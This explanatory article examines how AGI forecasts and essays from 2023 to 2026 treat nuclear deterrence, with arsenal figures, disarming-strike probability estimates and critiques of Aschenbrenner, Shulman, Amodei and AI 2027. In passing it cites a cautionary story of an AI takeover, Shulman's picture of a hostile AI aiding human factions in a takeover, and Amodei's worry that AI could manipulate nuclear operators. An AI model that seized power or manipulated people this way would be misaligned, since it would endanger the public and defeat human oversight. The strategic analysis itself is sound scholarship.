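# Nuclear deterrence in AGI scenario forecasts, 2023 to 2026

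## What would a superintelligence have to do to end nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons today, and for most of the period since 1945 the threat of retaliation has limited how far one great power can push another. The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then of superintelligence, might remove that limit, and AI researchers and forecasters have been writing detailed accounts of their arrival since 2023. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many of these accounts are scenario forecasts, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how AI might develop, offered as plausible futures.

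Much in these scenarios depends on whether the country that leads in AI can also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that while deterrence holds, even a huge economic and military lead from AI will not let one state completely dominate another. If AI breaks deterrence, they said, the leader could threaten and coerce its adversaries in ways no state can now.

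### Why retaliation deters

Suppose one state could destroy another's cities, but the victim could still fire back afterwards. Attacking would be suicidal, however lopsided the two arsenals. Strategists call the ability to fire back a second-strike capability: a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. (A perfect one also goes by the name "splendid first strike".)

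The number of warheads a state owns therefore matters less than the number that would survive an attack, and being richer or better armed gives a state less of an advantage than one might think. Winter-Levy, drawing on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, says that contests between nuclear powers depend more on which side is willing to run the greater risk of escalation than on which side is stronger. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on the matters Moscow cares about most.

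Deterrence limits coercion but does not stop states from fighting. States sanction, spy on and sometimes bomb their nuclear-armed rivals, but they hesitate to threaten a rival's survival. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and Pakistan fought back. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) recounts that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional.

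To keep that ceiling in place, the larger nuclear powers spread their warheads over several kinds of launcher, because each kind is vulnerable in a different way:

- **Silos** are hard to destroy but easy to find, since they never move. A single missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten of them. Russia and the United States therefore keep silo missiles ready for launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before it lands. China is building the satellites and radars to do the same.
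- **Mobile launchers** are large trucks that survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none, because American politicians doubted that the public would accept nuclear missiles on the highway.
- **Submarines** can stay submerged for months. Most strategists regard them as the most survivable part of an arsenal, but each boat puts many warheads in one place.
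- **Aircraft** can take off at short notice but are exposed on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers at their bases in 2025, and the fleet shrank from about 67 to about 60.

An attacker has to defeat all of these at roughly the same time, because a breakthrough in finding submarines would not stop truck-mounted missiles hidden in a Siberian forest.

### The nine arsenals

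The best public warhead counts come from a small group of researchers who publish their estimates in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook and on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile adds warheads in storage, and the total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

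| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Ballistic-missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | 13 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 14 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | 6 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 4 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | 3 potentially operational |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | None |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | None (5 diesel-electric boats may carry nuclear cruise missiles) |
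| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | None operational |
| **World** | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** | |

These are estimates, and some are much less certain than others. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, since updated with 2026 figures, that most nuclear states publish essentially nothing about the size of their stockpiles. The American estimate is based on figures the government declassified as recently as 2024, while the Israeli one relies on guesses about plutonium and delivery platforms.

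The totals also don't show how differently the warheads are deployed. Russia has about 704 warheads on submarines, 892 on land-based intercontinental missiles and 200 at bomber bases, so an attacker would have to disable all three forces at once. Britain has only submarines, and normally one is at sea with about 40 warheads on board. An attacker who could find and destroy that submarine and hit the ports could eliminate the whole British deterrent. China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles. In a surprise attack, the depots would matter as much as the launchers, and China would have far fewer than its 620 warheads ready for immediate retaliation. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

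### Three ways to remove a second strike

Lalwani lists three ways a state could counter a rival's second-strike capability: destroying the weapons, disabling the system that orders their launch, or intercepting what the rival fires.

Destroying the weapons is mostly a problem of finding them. The attacker has to locate every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and aircraft, keep track of the ones that move, and hit them all within minutes or hours. In the unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a mobile launcher might be with its own nuclear warheads, so it doesn't need the launcher's exact location. Better tracking shrinks that area and reduces the number of warheads needed, so AI that can sift satellite images and intercepted signals looks useful. The attacker has little room for error. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200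 warheads. American submarines usually carry fewer, with four or five warheads on each of 20 missiles, but 80 to 100 warheads would still devastate any country.

Disabling a state's nuclear command and control would make its weapons unusable without destroying them. Command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. In the United States it includes more than 150 systems, from infrared satellites to airborne command posts. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and also the hardest to assess. But governments have planned for losing command. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order them to fire. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a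 system designed to retaliate automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone. With such arrangements in place, cutting communications might cause the launch it was meant to prevent. A more modest use of hacking would be to blind early-warning sensors or delay the launch order while other forces hunt for the launchers.

Interception, or missile defence, stops warheads after a rival has launched them. It has to work against a large salvo that includes decoys, and most land-based missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Missile defence also doesn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

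These routes differ in how much warning they give rivals. A state could apply better AI to intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might never notice. They would see it filling the oceans with sensors or building a continental missile shield, and would have time to respond. An attacker could also combine the routes by disrupting command, destroying most of the launchers and using a modest missile defence against the rest. Any serious plan would probably do this, since none of the three has to be perfect if the others are good enough.

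### Winning without an attack

A state with superintelligence might also make retaliation irrelevant while leaving its rival's nuclear weapons intact. Nuclear threats are believable when a government's survival or territory is at stake, but much less so over a lost export market or a defecting ally. The state could therefore try to get what it wants through steps that never give its rival a good enough reason to launch. It could outgrow its rival's economy many times over, draw away the rival's allies, sway its public or recruit its officials.

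Winter-Levy grants that new forms of power might bypass nuclear weapons in this way, but doubts it would be easy. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic strength of North Korea, yet they cannot make it do much against its will. Sanctions, propaganda and cyber operations have a poor record against nuclear-armed states in general.

That record is good evidence that wealth alone is not enough to coerce a nuclear power. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has yet tried to subvert a government with persuasion and espionage far beyond human skill. The record also concerns attempts to force a nuclear state to change course, and there is no close precedent for a leader that instead grows until its rival's consent no longer matters.

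### How good would a disarming strike have to be?

The military routes are demanding. If a rival had 300 warheads, about as many as France, a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 15. If missile defences then stopped 90% of those, an average of 1.5 warheads would still arrive.

Although an average of 1.5 warheads would arrive, it is possible that none would. Each of the 300 warheads has a 5% chance of surviving the strike and then a 10% chance of getting past the defences, so its overall chance of arriving is 0.5%. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none arrives is 0.995^300, or about 22%. So even if the strike and defences together stop an average of 99.5% of the warheads, the attacker still has about a 78% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion on its own soil.

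Better performance quickly changes the result, but a larger arsenal offsets the improvement. The table shows the same calculation for 300 warheads and for Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads.

| Destroyed by the strike | Stopped by defences | 300 warheads: expected arrivals | 300 warheads: chance of none | 1,796 warheads: expected arrivals | 1,796 warheads: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
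| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% | 9 | about 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.18 | 84% |

If the strike and the defences each succeed 99% of the time, the attacker of the smaller arsenal has about a 3% chance of being hit. To reduce that to 1%, each would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time.

Specialists disagree about whether 1.5 expected warheads is too many, which is a political judgement. Most academic theorists hold that an attacker who cannot get very near to 100% gains nothing that matters, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating. Proponents of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think that being able to partially disarm a rival makes a country's own threats more believable. On that view, AI could weaken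 deterrence well before anyone reaches the bottom row of the table.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', because warheads travel in groups and share hiding places. If the 300 warheads sit on six submarines, 50 to a boat, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each boat, the expected number of arrivals is still 1.5. But the chance that none arrives rises from 22% to about 74%, because the attacker will probably sink all six. If one boat escapes, about five warheads get through. The same average therefore combines a likely complete success with a smaller chance of disaster. Britain is an extreme case, because it has some 40 warheads on the one boat at sea.

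Defences can also fail together, since all the interceptors run the same software and a decoy that fools one will probably fool the next. When a strike looks nearly perfect on paper, shared failures account for almost all the remaining risk. Suppose planners calculate that the tracking system and the defences will each work 99% of the time, but there is a one in twenty chance that the rival has deceived both, so that each works only half the time. In that case 75 warheads arrive. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected number of arrivals rises from 0.03 to nearly 4. The chance that none arrives can't rise much above 95%, however much engineers improve the interceptors.

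The attacker also can't measure that one-in-twenty figure beforehand. Winter-Levy points out that a state can't rehearse an attack on every submarine its rival owns, and it can't test malware on the rival's real launch network without appearing to start a war. It has to rely on simulations, whose accuracy is limited by what it knows about some of the most secret systems in the world. A superintelligence could presumably build better simulations, but it would still have to persuade whoever gives the order to risk the country's cities on an untested plan.

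### The texts and what their silences mean

The accounts of AGI that discuss nuclear weapons, or avoid the subject, belong to different genres, and how much weight a claim carries depends on the genre.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series of argumentative essays *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would probably be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast told as a story with two endings. Many of the same people then wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation with six named authors (Tremlett, *AI 2040*, 2026). Axios reported on it on 9 July 2026 (*First look*, 2026).

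*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Advanced AI possible futures*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios for policymakers. There are also cautionary stories about an AI seizing power, such as Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, cites Clymer's story on its *About Us* page as an example of a high-quality alternative to its own scenario.

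| Text | Author | Date | Form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Argumentative essays | Argue that superintelligence is a national security matter and that the United States must win |
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Clymer | 2025 | Cautionary story | Describe one way an AI takeover could happen |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | Strategy paper | Propose MAIM as a deterrence regime |
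| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Scenario forecast | "Predictive accuracy" |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | CFG | 2025 | Set of five scenarios | Help policymakers with present decisions |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Recommendation told as a scenario | Show what governments should do |

Forecasters have a reason to describe what they think most likely, because events can prove them wrong. Essayists choose their reasons to persuade, but readers can test each one. The writer of a cautionary story needs a possible path to disaster and can choose one that avoids awkward obstacles. A recommendation describes events as its writers would like them to go. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, describes *AI 2040*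 as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If American and Chinese leaders handle their arsenals sensibly in *AI 2040*, that is evidence of what its writers want from governments, but only weak evidence of what they expect.

A single text can also mix genres. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* was finished first, with no particular outcome in mind. The "slowdown" ending was then written to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so its events are a poorer guide to what the writers expected.

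A scenario's omissions are harder to interpret than its explicit claims. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence could probably remove a nuclear deterrent, and others can check his reasons. When a story doesn't mention submarines, the author may think they won't matter, may assume that someone dealt with them outside the narrative, may have cut the passage for length, or may never have considered the question. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that each detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written, so he and his co-authors weighed plausibility against the value of being specific. Anyone writing under that constraint leaves out many things on which they hold firm opinions. Some omissions in *AI 2027* may also come from the rewriting, since four authors supplied the content and Alexander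 rewrote it to be more engaging.

When a scenario doesn't mention nuclear deterrence, readers can sometimes infer what its plot assumes, but less about what its author thinks. If one country imposes its will on a nuclear-armed rival and the rival never retaliates, the rival must have lost its second-strike capability or its willingness to use it. The plot depends on that assumption even if the author never considered it.

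## What did the insider essays claim about disarming nuclear rivals?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) lists several ways the leader in superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival. Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the AI industry, raised the same possibility in a 2023 interview, as did Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a January 2026 essay. Shulman and Amodei are more cautious about nuclear weapons than Aschenbrenner, but all three expect a large lead in AI to become a large military lead.

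### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly advance AI by doing the research themselves. In an earlier chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The result would be billions of artificial scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best humans.

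If a government put them to work on weapons, he expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth and precision weapons. Meanwhile, robots would set off an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories and physical production grows very fast. The leader would then have more weapons as well as better ones.

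Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of which was beyond Iraqi understanding.

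He then extends the advantage from tanks to nuclear weapons, with growing confidence. He first writes that it "seems likely" the leader could pre-empt a nuclear deterrent. A paragraph later, he writes that there would be "no contest" and that the leader could obliterate a rival's military without taking significant casualties. He offers only a list of possible technologies between the two claims.

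The numbers in the middle of the argument are consistent. If a century of progress takes less than a decade, each calendar year brings at least ten years' worth, so a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the coalition from Iraq.

A country with a two-year lead might have designs for a new generation of weapons but not yet the factories to build them in overwhelming numbers. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals'. But at 30% a year, an economy grows almost 14-fold in ten years and only about 70% in two. His argument works only if robot factories multiply much faster than the economy as a whole. That could happen, but he doesn't show that it would.

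### The ways to remove a deterrent

Aschenbrenner names six kinds of technology that could help the leader disarm a nuclear rival. Most fit one of the three routes Lalwani lists: destroying the rival's weapons, disabling its command, and intercepting what it fires.

| Technology | What it would do | Support in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensors and analysis | Locate mobile launchers and even the quietest of today's submarines | Assertion |
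| Mouse-sized drones, in the millions or billions | Slip behind enemy lines, then find, sabotage and "decapitate" the nuclear forces | Assertion |
| Better missile defence | Stop missiles with improved sensors and targeting | Analogy with Iran's 2024 attack on Israel |
| Mass-produced interceptors | Meet each incoming missile with thousands of interceptors | Assertion, on condition that an industrial explosion happens |
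| Unknown new science | For example, deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely | Speculation |
| Superhuman hacking | Shut down the armed forces of states without superintelligence | Assertion, about armed forces in general |

The only measured result behind any of these claims is the interception of Iran's attack. Aschenbrenner recalls that Iran launched 300 missiles and that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted "99%". About half of those weapons were in fact slow drones, and none was nuclear. Even if the same rate held against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 18 would get through, which could destroy more than a dozen American cities. That is presumably why Aschenbrenner also includes vast numbers of interceptors.

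He doesn't say what signal the sensors would pick up from submarines, at what range, or how the rival's navy might respond. He also doesn't explain how mouse-sized drones would cross a continent or get into a sealed silo. One reader, commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum critique of the essay, objected that drones so small could carry too little battery to do much that was useful, but found it plausible that AI would affect nuclear deterrence by other means.

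Nobody has built these machines, so it would be unfair to ask for test results. Aschenbrenner is betting that enough intelligence will solve almost any engineering problem, and the table gives examples of what it might produce. He explicitly treats the remote deactivation of warheads as an extra, since he thinks the leader would win without it. But readers who don't already accept the bet will find little in the list to change their minds. Whether any of these devices could work in time is a separate question.

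But in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner lists among the dangers of superintelligence new kinds of nuclear weapons, which he suggests might let states expand their arsenals by orders of magnitude and deliver the warheads undetectably. A rival with those weapons would be much harder to disarm than Russia or China is today. He could answer that only the leader would have them, but then the claim about disarming rivals would depend on how far behind the rival is and would hardly apply to a close race.

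### Iraq could not retaliate

The Gulf War is good evidence for part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It showed that a technological lead of a few decades can make the size of an army almost irrelevant, and that the advantage can come from finding and hitting targets more accurately, which a disarming strike would also require.

Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 but no nuclear weapons. Any Iraqi forces that survived the coalition's first strike could do little damage to the United States, so the coalition had time. It spent months moving troops into Saudi Arabia, then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has minutes or hours. If Iraq had owned ten nuclear missiles that could reach the United States, it is hard to imagine the coalition fighting the same war, even with excellent tank sights.

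Success also means something different in the two cases. Armies judge conventional battles by totals and averages, so destroying more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31 is a rout, and it would still have been one with 60 losses. In a nuclear attack, a handful of surviving weapons can make the decision to attack a mistake. The analogy shows that technology can produce lopsided averages, but not that it can eliminate the last few survivors.

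During the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks, and coalition aircraft hunted the trucks for weeks over open desert. The US Air Force's own survey later found no firm proof that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. So the coalition failed at the task that most resembles disarming a nuclear power, despite its technological lead and its control of the sky. Sensors have improved enormously since then, and Aschenbrenner could say that superintelligence would fix poor sensing. But his argument would then depend on future sensors rather than on the Gulf War.

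Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence to the first atomic bombs, but in that case a country had a decisive weapon and did not impose its will on its rival. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the American stockpile was small at first.

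### How large a lead, and what China would do

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives several estimates of the lead required. He writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq, and that a couple of years would mean complete dominance. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he finds it plausible that "mere months" would be enough, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from much smarter ones.

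Aschenbrenner supports the claim about a lead of months with different technologies, which don't fit the nuclear case well. He suggests that the first superintelligences might win through hacking, through small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and official along with their families, or through engineered bioweapons for which the rival has no cure. Hacking might stop a launch, but the other two are meant to terrorise a government into surrender, and they leave its armed submarines at sea. States also invented sealed orders and automatic retaliation for threats like killing a country's whole leadership. Even if a lead of years could disarm a rival, he gives much less reason to think that a lead of months could.

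He expects the Chinese Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms once the party understands what AGI means. By his account, China had already shown that it could make usable AI chips, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. American AI laboratories, he says, were so poorly secured that Chinese spies could steal the key methods, or even the finished AI. China might then run its own intelligence explosion with less caution and reach superintelligence first.

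Aschenbrenner sees two conflicting possibilities if China falls behind, one of which is an attack. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will at least initially be "tremendous". He explains in a footnote that each side will want to disable the other's AI computing clusters before the other gains a lasting physical advantage, such as an impenetrable missile defence. He also notes that AGI may arrive at about the time some analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan, and he sees a real chance of a world war at the same time.

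The other possibility is a deal, which he would have the United States offer China and other adversaries once it is clearly going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. He thinks they would take the deal because they would know they couldn't win. His plan therefore uses the power to disarm China as leverage, and he doesn't call for the United States to carry out the strike.

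A clear American lead would also give China a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner recognises this, and he proposes offering China a deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. He doesn't explain why China would wait for the offer. He imagines the attack as a strike on data centres and says little about what China would do with its nuclear weapons in the meantime, although a government that expected to lose them could disperse them, build more or prepare them to launch faster.

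### Shulman and Amodei

Shulman made a similar comparison with Iraq a year earlier. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2023, he estimates that American forces inflicted losses at about 100 to 1 in the opening phases of both Iraq wars, largely because their weapons were accurate. He expects AI to bring another jump of that kind by making better use of sensor data. He says it "may" find all of a rival's hidden submarines, letting an attacker strike them first, and may also find the trucks that carry mobile nuclear weapons. He gives the example of India and Pakistan, which he says move their weapons around for fear of a decapitating strike.

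Shulman's argument is tighter than Aschenbrenner's because he explains that Iraq and submarines are linked by the need to work out where the enemy is. It is also more modest. He offers it only as a possibility, and he is describing how a hostile AI might strengthen human factions that sided with it during a takeover, rather than how one state might disarm another.

Shulman is bolder about the military balance in general. He argues that a major power left out of an AI-driven industrial expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it. He also imagines leading powers building robot armies so they can neutralise any attack from a rival. Those remarks imply that the weaker state could no longer destroy its rival's cities with nuclear weapons, since otherwise it would not be helpless, but he doesn't draw that connection there.

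Patel countered the example of the Iraq wars by pointing out that the Taliban and the Vietcong beat the United States with much older weapons. Shulman replied that American technology in those wars could destroy any fixed position, but that the Americans failed to suppress scattered fighters under legal and ethical constraints. He thinks AI surveillance would solve that problem too. This matters for nuclear forces because the hardest parts of an arsenal to destroy are the mobile ones.

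Amodei's first long essay on the subject, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, somewhat as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Its adversaries would eventually rather join than "fight a superior foe". This is close to Aschenbrenner's deal, but Amodei does not claim in the discussion of peace and governance that the coalition could remove anyone's nuclear weapons.

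Amodei hopes the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant as they were when the Cold War ended. The United States was dominant in 1991 even though the Soviet arsenal was still intact, so if that year is the model, superiority doesn't require disarming rivals. The phrase is too brief to prove that Amodei had this in mind.

The same essay answers Aschenbrenner's general bet better in its discussion of the limits on intelligence than in its passages about war. Amodei argues that intelligence is also limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules, and the laws of physics. Intelligence can find ways around some of these over time, but it "isn't magic fairy dust". He was writing mostly about medicine, but the limits apply just as well to finding a submarine. Even a very clever analyst can use only the signals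 that reach a sensor, and building and placing new sensors takes time.

By January 2026 he had taken up nuclear weapons directly. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries that an autocracy with powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could conquer other states with swarms of autonomous drones. Nuclear deterrence is the first objection he considers. He replies that he is "not totally sure we can be confident" in it, because such an AI might:

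- detect and strike nuclear submarines
- manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure
- hack the satellites that watch for launches.

Hacking warning satellites is a weaker threat than hunting submarines because it would not affect boats already at sea. Aschenbrenner's list doesn't include manipulating the operators, which would target the part of a deterrent that engineers can't harden.

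Amodei also describes ways to get around a nuclear deterrent that still works. An AI might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without ever creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. An attacker might also call the defender's bluff, since it's unclear whether a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one that could conquer it. He notes that a disagreement between two states about whether AI has undermined deterrence could itself destabilise their relations.

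He concedes that perhaps none of this is feasible and the deterrent may still hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. In a footnote, he recommends that nuclear-armed democracies strengthen their deterrents, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI.

Aschenbrenner mostly imagines the United States as the attacker, while Amodei imagines democracies as the target. If there were a 10% chance that an attacker could disarm its enemy, the defender would have good reason to worry, but the attacker would be reckless to try. Amodei's conclusion therefore needs far less evidence than Aschenbrenner's, and someone could accept it while believing that Aschenbrenner is probably wrong.

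In the January essay, Amodei also likens a contest between a country that has powerful AI and one that doesn't to a war between humans and mice. Later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Aschenbrenner thought a similar lag would put a country about where Iraq was in the 1991 Gulf War, a gap of decades rather than centuries. But Amodei doesn't say that the Marines could disarm a nuclear power. Like the Gulf War comparison, his doesn't account for nuclear retaliation, because swordsmen have no way to destroy the Marines' home cities after losing the battle.

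All three men have a stake in how people see AI. Amodei runs an AI company and uses the danger from China to argue against selling it chips, and Aschenbrenner later started an investment firm. Shulman's interview is the least tied to a policy campaign, and he was the first of the three to raise the vulnerability of submarines. Their interests are a reason to check most carefully the claims that support the speaker's own recommendations, though those interests don't settle who is right.

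### Does the argument create the race it describes?

Some critics object less to Aschenbrenner's claims about technology than to the effect of writing about it this way. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies securitisation theory from international relations, which holds that security threats are partly a matter of persuasion. If somebody with authority declares that a thing threatens the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures that it would normally reject. The critic gives the example of a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody expects that country to bomb the power station, though people might expect it to respond with bombing if a missile killed five of its citizens.

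The critic draws on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to dangers to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Sears found that states tended to fail when they treated the danger as a matter of national survival, and did better when they treated it as a shared threat. Aschenbrenner writes firmly from the national perspective, mentioning "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times by the critic's count.

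The historical argument is stronger than the word counts, which are thin evidence because a writer can care about humanity without using the word. Governments have raced against opponents who weren't really racing. The United States feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. If Washington comes to believe that only superintelligence can keep it safe, it may race regardless of what Beijing is doing, and Beijing may then start racing too.

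The critic argues that a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack first, with conventional or nuclear weapons. To avoid this, the United States would have to gain the ability to disarm China before China realised the United States was close to having it. A project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be very hard to hide from an attentive government, and if China is not paying attention, much of the case for racing against it no longer holds.

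That is a real problem for Aschenbrenner, but the dilemma leaves out a middle case. China could understand that AI matters enormously and still be unsure whether, or when, its submarines and mobile missiles would become vulnerable. Attacking the United States would also be extremely dangerous for China, because the United States has its own deterrent. The critic adds that war seems to be the default outcome in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about competition over AI. But players are responding to the game's rules, so the result is only weak evidence about how governments would act.

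*Against Aschenbrenner* starts from the same premises as Aschenbrenner but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If a race would wreck deterrence and might start a war, both governments have a reason not to race. The critic points to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to surrender an advantage it already holds.

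Aschenbrenner replies to much of this in *Situational Awareness*. He expects China to notice AGI whatever anyone writes, because it will see the leaps in capability, the trillion-dollar computing clusters and the soaring value of AI companies. On that view, he is describing a race that is coming anyway, and the United States will handle it more safely with a two-year lead than with a two-month one because it could use the extra time to make the AI safe.

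Aschenbrenner also doesn't trust an agreement to hold back AI. He argues that the arms control treaties of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would gain little. An agreement on AI would be more like an agreement to own no nuclear weapons at all. If a few months' lead were decisive, a single secret programme could put its owner far ahead, and each side would fear that the other had started one. The critic answers that good enough surveillance, backed by an implicit threat of force, might deter cheating. They disagree partly about how easily a government could hide a large AI project. Both have a consistency problem on this point, because the critic needs such projects to be visible to police a treaty, and Aschenbrenner needs China to see that it has lost before it will accept a deal.

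The reply defends racing better than it defends talking about disarmament. Aschenbrenner could have argued for an American lead on grounds of safety, or to prevent Chinese domination, without telling China that it would probably lose its deterrent. But his proposed bargain depends on China believing something like this. China has to conclude that it can't win, without deciding to strike while it still can. His main reassurance is a promise of noninterference, and he doesn't say whether China would keep its nuclear weapons under the deal.

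## What happens to nuclear weapons in the two endings of AI 2027?

Each ending of *AI 2027* includes a US–China deal, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors, like Aschenbrenner, don't say what happens to the nuclear weapons. They mention nuclear weapons several times, mostly in a clause or a footnote. In those passages, two governments fear a disarming strike, but none occurs.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By August 2027, AI systems have made OpenBrain's research about 25 times faster and DeepCent's about 10 times faster. China, which stole one of OpenBrain's models in February, is two months behind.

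### The questions officials ask in August 2027

Nuclear weapons first come up that month, when American defence officials start to consider seriously whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI-driven hacking might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". These questions were only hypothetical a year earlier. The President wonders whether it would be safe to connect the AIs to the military's command-and-control networks. Diplomats consider what an AI treaty might look like, and whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence.

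An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that discussions of military AGI generally leave out nuclear deterrence, and that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who develops AGI first. Officials in *AI 2027* ask whether AGI breaks deterrence, but nobody in the story answers them.

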